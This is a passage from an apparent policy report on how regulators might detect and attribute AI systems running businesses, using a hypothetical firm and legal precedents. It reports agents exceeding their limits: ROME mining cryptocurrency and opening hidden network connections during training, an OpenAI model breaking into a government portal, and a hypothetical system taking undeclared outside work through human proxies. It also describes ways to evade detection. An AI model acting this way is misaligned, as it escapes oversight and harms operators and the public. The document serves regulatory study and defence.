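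Operators can disguise training, though this usually makes training less efficient. In the simulations, the most effective trick was to vary how much work the chips did between updates, which hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day the test still caught 87 per cent of such runs, and in small experiments the trick required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. The test can also flag an operator that isn't training a model, because it detects a rhythm that large batches of inference can share. If Halden translated all its catalogues in one nightly batch, it might look as if it were training a model.

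Kimpson's method comes closest to a regulator's problem because it looks for departures from declared work, and a discrepancy is a departure from what someone declared. It does not require examples of forbidden work. It detected all 188 training episodes that he hid among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. However, the recording of declared work has to be complete and honest. When he left the idle chip out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. When he slipped 90 seconds of training into the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the system completely missed one kind of disguised training, and nothing warned the inspector. A regulator who arrives after a discrepancy has appeared would have no earlier recording to trust.

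At Halden, a perfect classifier would label forgotten test servers as idle and a simple trading bot as non-AI work. The second label would be useful because timing could not separate a bot from an AI. But translation, advertising copy that the director supervises, and outside jobs that the system took on by itself are all inference. The classifier would therefore not distinguish the supervised copy from the outside jobs, which is the distinction a regulator most needs.

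### Compute intensity

Compute intensity is the amount of computing used per unit of revenue or recorded output. Halden spends €45,000 on computing for €60,000 of sales, a ratio of 0.75. If it spent only the €5,000 that the engineer thinks its translations need, the ratio would be about 0.08. Several ordinary businesses also have high compute intensity and no payroll, so this combination is not enough to show that an AI runs a company. The figures in this table are invented.

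| Business with no payroll | Monthly sales | Monthly computing | Ratio | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run business | €60,000 | €45,000 | 0.75 | The system's instructions and approvals |
| Lawful software firm building a product | €20,000 | €45,000 | 2.25 | Investors' payments, contractors' invoices, development files |
| Shell company paying for someone else's computing | €60,000 | €45,000 | 0.75 | Log-ins to the machines, links with the customer |
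| Reseller of computing | €50,000 | €45,000 | 0.90 | Customers' usage, which should match the bill |

A computing reseller has a high ratio of computing costs to sales because it resells what it buys at a small margin. A young software firm may have no sales, which leaves the ratio undefined. Neither firm needs a payroll if its founders live on savings and it hires contractors. A high ratio therefore helps distinguish an AI-run business from an ordinary one such as a bakery, but hardly helps distinguish it from resellers and young software firms, the companies it most resembles.

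Low compute intensity does not rule out AI activity either. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, at a cost of about $75. If it earned $500 a day, its ratio of compute costs to revenue would be only 0.15, which would not draw attention to its accounts. High compute intensity tends to identify AI businesses that are inefficient or not yet profitable. Bollinger and colleagues also describe an agent that reorganised its own work without prompting and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. If Halden's system did the same with its undeclared work, the unexplained €40,000 would shrink to €4,000.

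Prices also distort the measure. A company with free credits from its cloud provider may report almost no cost for heavy computing use, while one that buys its chips outright may show a large expense one year and very little the next. Chip-hours per translated page would be a better measure than computing spending per euro of sales, if Halden keeps the records.

The expected amount of computing is an estimate. The engineer's €5,000 would have to be nine times too low to explain Halden's whole bill, which seems a large error. But running a much larger model than the job needs, or leaving expensive chips idle between orders, could account for a good part of the difference. Before treating the ratio as evidence of hidden work, an investigator should test the estimate by asking for the model's name and running a sample of catalogues through it, which would cost very little.

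### Traffic to model providers

An agent that rents inference has to contact the model's provider at every step of its reasoning. Only a few companies can serve the most capable models. Encryption hides the content of these requests, but a network operator can still see which provider a machine contacts, and when. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a cybersecurity director who called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", but they themselves rate its feasibility as only medium.

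Traffic volume is a weak signal because so many people and programs now use these services. A company with fifty programmers may send far more requests than a single autonomous agent. The amounts of data are also small. At about four bytes a token, the 5 million tokens a busy agent produces in a day come to 20 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs. The documents it sends to the model would add to that, perhaps many times over, but a few minutes of video could still exceed the total.

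Traffic to a model provider is more informative when a business has no declared reason for it. If machines at the furniture warehouse contacted a provider every few seconds through the night, an investigator could reasonably ask why. At Halden, translating the catalogues already requires a model, so some traffic would be normal. Investigators would need to know how many requests that work requires. They could then compare that number with the provider's logs, if the provider kept any.

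When an operator runs an agent on a downloaded model, the agent sends no requests to a model provider, and the operator gets no bill from one. According to Bollinger and colleagues, a fully local system leaves almost no outside traces. When such an agent visits a website, it can use the same browser and internet connection as a person at that machine, so a shop that takes its order or a bank that receives its payment may have no technical reason to suspect an AI.

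Self-hosting has limits. According to one software engineer, models on consumer machines costing less than $5,000 had very limited reasoning abilities. A stronger system needs better chips, and buying or renting those should produce an invoice. But an operator can rent the chips from a cloud company and install a downloaded model on them. The cloud company sees a customer using sixteen chips heavily, and no model provider receives any traffic. Halden's bill for "hosting" would fit this arrangement, so a lack of provider traffic should not persuade a regulator that no AI is involved.

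### The mining that looked like a break-in

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the team that built the AI agent ROME, describes an incident that shows how misleading outside measurements can be. The team was training ROME, which writes software, through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. ROME could run programs but was supposed to stay inside closed test environments.

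The team met urgently after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured network controls or an outside intruder. These guesses were sensible because misconfigured servers are common and people often mine on other people's machines, as they did at the university in Rio de Janeiro.

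The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system records and the agent's training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic.

The agent diverted some of the team's chips to mining cryptocurrency. In another case, it opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such connections can let someone bypass a firewall. Neither action was part of the agent's assigned tasks or necessary to complete them, so this was autonomous AI activity.

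The firewall alerts alone could not have shown that an AI started the mining, because mining traffic looks much the same whether a criminal, an employee or an AI starts it. A power meter would probably have shown even less, since the chips were already meant for heavy computing. A workload classifier might have recognised mining, but an investigator would then have had good reason to suspect a human thief. The internal logs changed the conclusion, and one organisation held all of them.

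This evidence calls for some caution because it comes from the team's own account. The team gave no figure for the computing lost and did not say where any coins went. It ruled out the task prompts as the source of the behaviour, but an agent also reads the files it works on. The team drew its training tasks from more than 20,000 public software projects and later tested whether malicious files in such projects could steer an agent. It did not discuss whether such a file had prompted the mining. If one had, the agent would still have acted without the team's approval, but an outsider might have chosen its goal.

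Investigators could try the same comparison at Halden by checking the hours when computing use jumped against the translation system's job log. A match would prove more if the system ran outside jobs less often. Suppose there were ten unexplained jumps, at unrelated times, and all ten happened while the system was running outside jobs. If those jobs took up a tenth of the month, the chance of ten accidental matches would be one in 10 billion. If they took up half the month, it would be about one in a thousand. If the system ran them continuously, every jump would match a job regardless of its cause, and investigators would have to read what the system had done in each job.

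## Who is in control when people or companies front the activity?

A front separates the name on a record from whoever makes the decisions. Tax evaders use shell companies and human proxies this way, and an AI system could do the same. To find out who is in control, a regulator can ask who set the aim of the activity, who can redirect or stop it, and who benefits from the proceeds. The answers sometimes identify different parties, and the operator under investigation may hold much of the evidence.

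### Why the bank records can look the same

Suppose investigators find an account that Halden never declared. Customers pay €50,000 into it each month. Of this, €30,000 goes to a second company abroad, €2,000 goes to the director and €18,000 stays in the account.

The director may be hiding his profits, in which case he owns the second company and the small monthly payment makes him look like an employee. Or the translation system may be running both companies, using the second one to buy computing and paying the director €2,000 for his signature. The bank statement would show the same names, dates and amounts either way.

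A bank can usually tell which login or signature authorised a payment, but not who decided to make it. If the director approves a list of payments every Monday, the bank does not know whether he wrote the list or received it. Following the money further may show that a person is benefiting, for example if the second company buys a holiday home that the director's family uses. But a lack of private spending would not show that an AI is in charge, since a human evader can leave money abroad for years.

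In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax abuse and financial secrecy, describes how an AI might come to need a company. An AI told to design an appealing shoe might decide to sell the shoes to find out whether people like them. It could then invent a person with a fabricated passport image, buy a ready-made company, or hire someone remotely to set one up.

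Knobel also describes a person who uses AI to design an elaborate scheme of companies and false identities. That person is still the beneficial owner, so forged documents and complicated ownership are compatible with either explanation. His article is openly speculative and identifies no company that an AI controls.

### Three arrangements behind one company

In the simplest arrangement, a person uses an AI as a tool. Halden's director, for example, supervises the agents that write advertising copy.

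In another arrangement, a company director is paid a monthly fee to act for an AI and signs whatever documents arrive by email. He may know that an AI sends them, or he may believe he works for a businesswoman abroad.

A person may also have stopped supervising an AI they own. The director set up the translation system and owns the company, but he has not looked at its job list for a year. The system has since started taking outside work, and the payments collect in an account it opened in Halden's name.

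*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks when AI agents trade, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only gives advice. At the second, it carries out types of transactions that people have approved in advance. At the third, it acts within a general policy and people review it periodically. At the highest, people set only broad goals and limits.

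These levels describe how closely people supervise an agent, but not whom it works for. If an AI gave instructions to a hired director who signed every payment, the AI would look closely supervised. An owner who skips his reviews leaves the system at the highest level, even if the company's written policy puts it lower.

The usual legal framework also fits the hired director badly. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats the person or institution as the principal and the AI agent as acting under delegated authority, so the question is whether every economically important step stayed within the principal's instructions. That test works well for a tool or a neglected system, but a hired director carries out the AI's instructions.

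### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

An AI that needs a human proxy can already advertise for one. RentAHuman.ai opened in February 2026 as a marketplace for AI agents to hire people, and within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 job offers the site showed publicly on 20 February and found a median pay of $25 per worker.

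The site's records show that people or programs posted 204 offers through the ordinary website and 99, or 32.7 per cent of the total, through channels meant for software. Fifty-two of the 99 came with an API key, a code that lets a program send instructions to the site. The other 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools.

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signatures of automation:

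- Bursts of posts. Among offers from the software channels, 42 per cent of consecutive pairs were less than a minute apart, compared with 17 per cent on the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds.
- Reused templates. Comparing titles produced 55 groups of near-duplicates, including repeated software tasks from one MCP account.
- Callback addresses, where a program collects the results. One series asked workers to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and submit the answer to a web address.

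Some of the callback addresses were 127.0.0.1, which on any computer refers to that same computer. A worker who used it would have sent the answer to their own machine. A person writing an offer by hand would have no obvious reason to include such an address, so it is good evidence that software produced the text and suggests that nobody checked it carefully.

The other two signatures are weaker. A gap of less than a minute was about 2.5 times as common in the software channels as on the website, but this compares ways of posting rather than AIs with people. Anyone can paste a prepared text twenty times, and people who advertise often reuse their own wording. Links also appeared on the website, which accounted for 20 of the 33 offers that contained one.

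The five busiest accounts in the software channels posted 49 of the 99 offers. Four of them showed two of the three signatures, and the fifth showed all three. Mehta and Deshkumar call the signatures independent and argue that agreement between them strengthens the case for automation. But a single script that fills in a template would produce both rapid posts and similar titles, so those two signatures may be little more than one piece of evidence.

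Mehta and Deshkumar warn that access through a software channel does not prove autonomy. A person can use an API key or supervise an agent connected through MCP. Conversely, a program can operate a web browser and look like an ordinary visitor. The 32.7 per cent is therefore a minimum for posts made through software, not an estimate of how many came from autonomous AIs.

Mehta and Deshkumar report direct evidence of people automating abusive offers but only "suggestive evidence" of agents going beyond what their owners had approved. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, offered seven jobs, possibly without the programmer's knowledge. Another, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." They consider the detailed specifications and rapid posting consistent with an AI author, but a person could easily have written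 the text as a joke.

The study also sorted abusive offers into six classes, including fake accounts, impersonation and intelligence gathering. Four offers were for representing another person professionally. One advertised $60 an hour for a software engineer to attend job interviews and daily meetings under someone else's profile. This is close to what a human proxy does, but the offer came through the ordinary website and showed no particular sign of AI.

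Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It lists 35 entries across the six classes but 51 abusive offers in a test of screening rules. It reports 50,953 applications in one place and 29,953 in another, and its figures for filled jobs also conflict. By one count, workers had filled only 0.8 per cent of the available places. The study is therefore better evidence that software advertises for people than that many people now work for AIs.

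A hired worker sees the immediate task and a display name, and one MCP account used three different names. If Halden's director was hired this way, he could unknowingly give investigators the wrong answer about who employs him.

### Who set the aim, who can stop it, and who benefits?

The tests clearly show who is in control when a person uses an AI as a tool. In the other arrangements, a person may have formal powers that have little effect in practice, or real powers that they never use.

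| Arrangement | Who set the aim? | Who can redirect or stop it? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses an AI as a tool | The person | The person | The person |
| A person is paid to act for an AI | The AI | The person on paper, perhaps only the AI in practice | Mainly the AI; the person gets a fee |
| A person has stopped supervising an AI they own | The person at first, later the AI | The person, once they notice | The person, at least on paper |

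The aim can be hard to identify because somebody started every AI system and gave it some instruction. Knobel mentions the prompt "create a business to make money". If the AI then sells something illegal, the person chose the broad aim but not the means. Investigators should look for the first important step that nobody instructed or approved. At Halden, that might be the first outside job, if the director had limited the system to shop catalogues.

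The ability to stop an activity depends on more than legal authority. The hired director can close Halden's bank account with a letter, but if the AI also runs on other machines and has another company, this ends only Halden's part in the activity. The neglectful owner could stop everything by switching off the machines, but he doesn't know about the activity.

Investigators could ask the director to make the system refuse outside work for a day. If he changes a setting himself, he has practical control. If he has to ask somebody, investigators should find out who that is. A failed attempt proves less than a successful one, because he may be unable to stop the work or unwilling to.

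The power to redirect an activity is also better evidence of control than the power to end it. The cloud provider can shut down Halden's system by cutting off its machines, but it does not choose which jobs the system accepts.

The proceeds can be misleading too. Under current law, the money in Halden's accounts belongs to Halden, even when an AI decides how to spend it. If the system puts all of its undeclared income into computing, the neglectful owner has nothing extra to spend. But he could withdraw the money as soon as he found out about it, so it is reasonable to treat it as his company's money rather than AI wealth. The hired director has no such choice if the AI can replace him as soon as he takes more than his fee.

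The tests conflict most sharply over the neglectful owner. The AI chose the outside work, but the owner can stop it and is entitled to the profits. If only the choice of aim mattered, tax evaders would have an easy defence. They could give an AI a vague instruction, avoid looking at what it did and collect the money. So when the same person can redirect the activity and take the proceeds, that should count for more than who thought of a particular job.

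That would settle whose activity it was, but not whether the AI acted autonomously. A regulator can hold the owner responsible for the money and still conclude that the system needs restricting. The regulator should record the answers to all three tests separately, because naming a single "controller" would hide the disagreement among them.

### Where the evidence is

No single record answers all three questions, and different organisations hold the records.

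| Record | Who holds it | What it can help show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | The registrar, sometimes a separate ownership register | Who has formal control and a right to the profits | Whether that person acts for someone else |
| Bank authorisations | The bank | Who can move the money, and where it goes | Who decided on the payment |
| Wallet authorisations | A public blockchain, the wallet operator or the user's machine | Which key approved a transfer, and where it went | Who or what used the key |
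| Cloud contract | The cloud provider and its customer | Who can change or shut down the machines | What the machines were told to do |
| Model-provider logs | The model's provider, or a company that builds on the model | Who set the aim and what the AI did | Instructions given elsewhere |
| Messages to hired people | The worker, the marketplace or the messaging service | Who gives orders to whom | Whether the sender is a person or an AI |

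Company registers are the easiest source to consult, but they may contain false or incomplete names. The British form for creating a company asks for the name and address of each initial shareholder, and EU law requires member states to let people form at least private limited companies online. According to ACAMS Today, anyone can form a company in Estonia in less than two hours. In its 2025 index of more than 140 jurisdictions, the Tax Justice Network found that only a few have public registers of beneficial owners.

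Knobel proposes that every company should have at least one human, preferably a resident of the country, whose existence has been confirmed in person. A licensed professional could do the check, which would be repeated whenever ownership changed. He would also suspend remote company formation until officials can detect fabricated videos. The check would give the authorities somebody to hold liable, but it would not reveal who is in control, since a hired director like Halden's is a real person and would pass.

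Banks have an advantage over registers because they check customers before opening accounts and keep records of who approves payments. But Gong points out that software on public blockchains can control an address and trade from it without using a human customer's account. Mao and colleagues explain that OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, can let an AI control a wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises transfers. If the director has a copy of the key, the blockchain record of a transfer won't show whether the director or the AI used it.

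A wallet operator may also know who set a spending limit or who can replace a lost key. This information would help more than another month of transfer records, because whoever can change the limits has some power to redirect the activity. For cloud contracts, an investigator should likewise find out who can reset the password and cancel the service, as well as whose card pays the bill.

Model-provider logs come closest to showing the aim of the activity because they may contain the instructions. Providers can also search them on a larger scale than any outside investigator could. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry about a review Anthropic did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He said the company reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records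 and found no similar cases on Australian websites. Anthropic was describing a search of its own records, so the testimony shows that such searches are possible but not how much they miss.

Messages between a company's director and an AI system can show who is giving the instructions. A director who tells the system to "find more advertising clients" appears to be using a tool, while one who receives the message "sign the attached contract by Friday" from the system looks more like a proxy. But an evader might send himself such instructions so that he can blame an AI later. Investigators should compare the messages with server logs and with anything the director did without being asked.

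A self-hosted model leaves no provider logs, and an operator who also owns the chips has no cloud contract. Company and bank records still exist, as do invoices for equipment and electricity, but they provide little evidence of who chose the activity's aim. The best evidence, like the logs that tied ROME to the mining, is on machines that the operator controls and can erase.

Messages held by outsiders are more useful in that situation. If the system hired a translator through a marketplace, the translator may still have the system's instructions after someone has wiped Halden's machines. Private messages are harder to obtain than public offers, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not see any of those sent between posters and workers. Whether a regulator can compel people and companies to hand over such records is a separate legal question.

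### Could every agent carry an identifier?

Several groups are working on ways for AI agents to identify themselves and show what they may spend. One of the best known is ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard that Gong describes as a basis for agent registries. Mao and colleagues say it also supports spending limits, lets someone revoke an agent's permissions, and allows blockchain programs to treat agents differently from people.

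Other proposals concern payments. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, an agent would state the purpose of a payment before making it, which could give investigators useful evidence. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, produces receipts when software pays for online services. Gong also discusses "Know Your Agent" checks, which are similar to the checks banks make on their customers.

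Most of this was at an early stage when Mao and colleagues reviewed it in early 2026. ERC-8004 had seen limited use, and no version of the Agent Payments Protocol had been widely adopted. The Machine Payments Protocol was already operating, and they considered it the most mature of the group.

Even a well-designed system would identify only agents whose operators take part. An AI trying to stay below a wealth cap has good reason to omit its identifier and use a person's account. A voluntary label may also be of little use to an investigator, as RentAHuman.ai shows. The site's records include a field for the type of poster, which was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 from the software channels. This may not have been deliberate, since "human" was the default. The channel label was more useful because the site appears to have assigned it automatically, but it showed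 only how an offer had arrived.

A missing identifier is weak evidence that an agent is being hidden when few honest agents have one. Suppose 2 per cent of honest agents carry an identifier and no hidden agent does. A missing identifier is then only 1.02 times as likely for a hidden agent as for an honest one. If 95 per cent of honest agents carried one, the ratio would be 20. Registration becomes much more useful once nearly everyone complies. Even then, investigators would first have to establish that an agent, not a person, was using the account.

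An identifier also doesn't show who controls an agent. The director could register an agent in his own name and then stop supervising it, or register it as independent and secretly keep directing it. The second option would be tempting if income belonging to an AI were taxed less than his own.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. No money was involved, but the case shows how much a government may depend on the model's operator to learn who was responsible.

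During internal training and evaluation, the model was supposed to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It had difficulty finding the figures in public sources, then discovered a way to make the portal's server run commands without a password and looked through internal files for the answer.

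OpenAI set the aim, but the model chose the break-in without approval, so this was autonomous AI activity. OpenAI could have stopped the model but didn't notice what it was doing. Of the three arrangements, this case most resembles an owner who has stopped supervising an AI, although OpenAI was running a vast number of tests rather than neglecting a single system. The benefit test is of little use here because there were no proceeds.

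Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
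| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. There is no sign that anyone in the Australian government knew of the break-in during that time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

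Services Australia learned from the email what had happened and whose model had done it. Its staff could then test the portal and confirm the weakness, but this showed only that such a break-in was possible. They also searched their own logs to check that the model had done no more than OpenAI reported. Without the email, they would have had to notice the relevant log entries before they could work out whose software had made them.

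A government that relies on an operator's account may repeat any errors in it. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). That statement, much of which IT-Online reproduced, lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

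OpenAI found the incident only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review earlier tests. It has since extended that review back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Cases like these become known when an operator searches its records and decides to report what it finds, so they reveal little about how many others exist.

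Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) explains that these ask officials to consider a reporting deadline but do not create a duty to report or set a start date. Some other coverage presented the decision as a new reporting duty.

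A deadline that ran from discovery could have shortened the 29 days, but shortening the 54 days before OpenAI knew would have required better monitoring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. A reporting duty for AI developers might therefore produce evidence from Halden's supplier, if Halden has one. It would help much less with a director who runs a downloaded model and has stopped checking what it does.

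## What must a regulator prove before it acts?

A regulator can usually ask for records, freeze money and charge tax without proving that an AI was involved, because existing law lets authorities act on money whose source they cannot fully prove. Penalties are harder to impose, since they usually depend on what a person knew or should have known. Only confiscation under a hypothetical cap on AI wealth would require proof that the property was an AI's.

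### Is it necessary to know whether an AI did it?

Some people think enforcement should simply pursue whoever deployed, controlled or profited from the system. Halden owes the same tax on its undeclared sales whether the director, a bot or an AI found the customers. People can also be sent to prison, whereas Knobel, writing in ACAMS Today, doubts that any sanction would discourage an AI from breaking the law. He wants at least one human to be liable for every company. Holding people liable also stops evaders from escaping by blaming their software.

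The opposing view is that attribution becomes necessary if AI systems can own property, or if nobody can find a responsible person. A regulator cannot enforce a cap on an AI's holdings without deciding which property belongs to an AI. Knobel's article also supports this view, because he thinks it unlikely that anyone could be held liable if an AI, after an unrelated instruction, chose to set up a company and break the law. He proposes to deal with this by making someone liable in advance, whether or not that person did anything wrong.

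Knobel's doubts about sanctions would be weaker if AI systems had property to lose, as Salib and Goldstein argue. But a fine could work only if the regulator imposed it on the right AI.

In many cases both views lead to the same action. If the director can redirect the system and takes the profits, he or his company should pay. They lead to different actions in three cases:

- The director is a hired proxy. Pursuing people would reach only him and Halden, whereas a regulator that had identified the AI would also look for its other companies and cut off its computing.
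- An AI lawfully owns property but exceeds its cap. Pursuing people would not enforce the cap, because nobody else may have done anything wrong.
- An evader puts his income in the name of an AI that is below its cap. A regulator that asked only whether an AI earned the money might leave it alone. One that asked who profited would tax him.

The case for pursuing people is therefore stronger under current law, though the hired director is its main weakness. If AI systems could own property, a regulator would need both approaches.

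### Taxing income without proving its source

American investigators have long inferred hidden income from what people own and spend. Under the net-worth method, they calculate a taxpayer's assets minus debts at the start and end of a year. They add non-deductible spending, such as living expenses, to any increase in net worth. If the total is much higher than the declared income, they treat the excess as undeclared income.

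The U.S. Supreme Court set out the limits of this method in *Holland v. United States* (1954). Marion Holland and his wife, who ran a hotel, reported $31,265.92 of taxable income over three years, while their apparent net worth rose by $113,185.32. They said they had started with $113,000 in cash, kept in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box.

The government could not directly disprove this. Instead it showed that the Hollands had once lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20 and had lived apart for about eight years to save money. It also had evidence that the hotel's reported profits had fallen to about a quarter of the previous owner's, even though business had apparently grown, and that the couple had destroyed the cash-register tapes. The Court upheld their convictions for 1948. The jury had acquitted Mr Holland for the two earlier years.

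The Court worried about juries that treat a calculation as proof of a crime, because "bare figures have a way of acquiring an existence of their own". It therefore required prosecutors to do several things:

- establish the starting net worth with reasonable certainty;
- follow up explanations that they can reasonably check, or risk having the judge treat those explanations as true;
- show a likely taxable source for the increase;
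- prove that the taxpayer acted wilfully, which an understatement of income does not prove alone.

In *United States v. Massei* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not show a likely source of unexplained income if they rule out every possible non-taxable source. The government keeps the burden of proof in a criminal case, but in a civil dispute the tax authority's figure stands unless the taxpayer rebuts it. The Court gave no count of cases, but it said the method was first used against targets such as Al Capone in 1931 and later spread to ordinary taxpayers, which made mistakes more likely.

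Under the bank-deposits method, investigators add up a business's deposits, subtract loans, gifts and transfers between its own accounts, and add cash income that never reached the bank. If the total is well above declared receipts, the business may face a tax assessment. In a criminal case, the government still bears the burden of proof and must look for innocent sources of the deposits.

Both methods would work at Halden even if nobody knew who chose the work. Undeclared AI services are a likely source of income whether or not the director asked for them. His claim that the system acted alone would be an explanation for prosecutors to check. If he said the job logs would prove it and prosecutors never looked at them, *Holland* suggests a judge could assume he was right.

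However, the net-worth method would miss an AI that earns €50,000 a month and spends all of it on rented computing. Its company's net worth would not change, and computing is a deductible business cost. The deposits would reveal the sales, but there might be no profit to tax. An AI could become much more capable this way without owing any income tax, and a cap on what it holds at one time would not prevent this.

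### Making an owner explain

In the United Kingdom, an unexplained wealth order requires someone to explain how they obtained a particular property. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the High Court can make an order only if it is satisfied that:

- there is reasonable cause to believe that the person or company holds the property and that it is worth more than £50,000;
- there are reasonable grounds for suspecting that known lawful income could not have paid for it, or that it came from unlawful conduct;
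- the holder is a politically exposed person, such as a senior official of a country outside the European Economic Area, or there are reasonable grounds for suspecting that the holder or someone connected with it has been involved in serious crime.

If the recipient does not answer the order and has no reasonable excuse, a court in later civil proceedings will presume that the state can recover the property, unless someone shows otherwise. Any purported answer avoids this presumption, but a knowingly or recklessly false one can bring up to two years in prison. Prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, except in cases such as a prosecution for lying.

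The order is a way to gather evidence and does not transfer property. In the High Court's *NCA v Baker + Ors* (2020), the judge stressed this limited purpose and said the National Crime Agency (NCA) must use such intrusive powers proportionately. The agency had obtained three orders over London property that it linked to the late Rakhat Aliyev, a former Kazakh official. Its officer believed Aliyev had funded the foundation that held one house, partly because she had found nobody more likely. She had not mentioned his former wife, whom Forbes had listed among the richest people in Kazakhstan and whose lawyers identified her as the beneficial owner.

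The court discharged all three orders. The 36 Group's *National Crime Agency v Baker* (2023) explains that the court found the agency had neglected obvious lines of inquiry, and that a complex offshore structure is not enough to suggest wrongdoing. Investigators could easily make the same mistake with AI. If they find a complicated set of companies and no human owner, they may conclude that an AI is in control when they have missed a person.

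Authorities have used these orders rarely. Financial Institutions News' *Parliament publishes UWO briefing* (2022) reports nine orders in four cases from January 2018 to February 2022. A government answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists seven operations from 2018 to early 2025. Authorities had secured about £147 million in assets through those operations and recovered £22 million, with some investigations continuing. The Home Office's *Unexplained wealth orders annual report 2024 to 2025* (2026) records five orders from five applications in the year to May 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Unexplained Wealth Orders* (2026), one of these led to the sale of a property for £1.1 million, and another to a settlement that should bring in about £20 million.

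Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025) considers the record a failure, with only four successes in eight known investigations. It gives total recoveries as £23.1 million in one place and £43.1 million in another. The difference equals the expected £20 million settlement, which one figure may include and the other omit. The Home Office replies that the orders are for exceptional cases. Courts also sometimes side with the authorities. Mondaq's *Unexplained Wealth Orders* describes a 2026 decision in which the High Court rejected a challenge to an order over about £6 million held by a graduate student.

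If Halden were in England, its undeclared account might justify an order, because tax evasion counts as a serious crime. The unexplained computing alone would not, because it is neither property nor evidence of a crime. The current *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* also lets the court demand answers from a company's directors, even if they live abroad, and from any person whose instructions the board usually follows. An AI that tells Halden's director what to sign would fit that description if the law treated it as a person.

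### Why a statistical signature cannot justify a penalty

The law requires more evidence for more serious action. Reasonable suspicion can be enough to start an inquiry. In *NCA v Baker*, the High Court quoted an older definition of suspicion as "I suspect but I cannot prove". Most civil claims require a court to find a fact more likely than not, but some require more. An American tax authority that alleges civil fraud, for example, needs clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires a higher standard still, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court preferred to describe reasonable doubt as doubt that would make someone hesitate to act.

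In the earlier worked example, one signature could justify asking for records, but it left the probability of an AI cause far below the civil standard. Three independent signatures raised the probability to 54 per cent. A regulator that penalised every business with that result would be wrong 46 times in 100, even though 54 per cent appears to meet that standard.

Even a much higher percentage would describe a group of businesses rather than Halden in particular. All the businesses with the same signature would get the same result, although the regulator could tell many of them apart by inspecting their logs. It would be unfair to penalise Halden for resembling other companies when better evidence was available.

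Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government skips that inspection. From 2015, officials used annual income records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often divided a yearly total evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the other six. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have earned money while claiming benefits, even if they claimed only for fortnights in which they had no income.

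Until Robodebt, officials contacted recipients and asked employers for information before deciding whether a debt existed. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the figure or face a debt and an automatic 10 per cent penalty, according to a copy of the official inquiry's report from Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* quotes the central objection, that an annual average cannot establish what a person earned in a particular fortnight.

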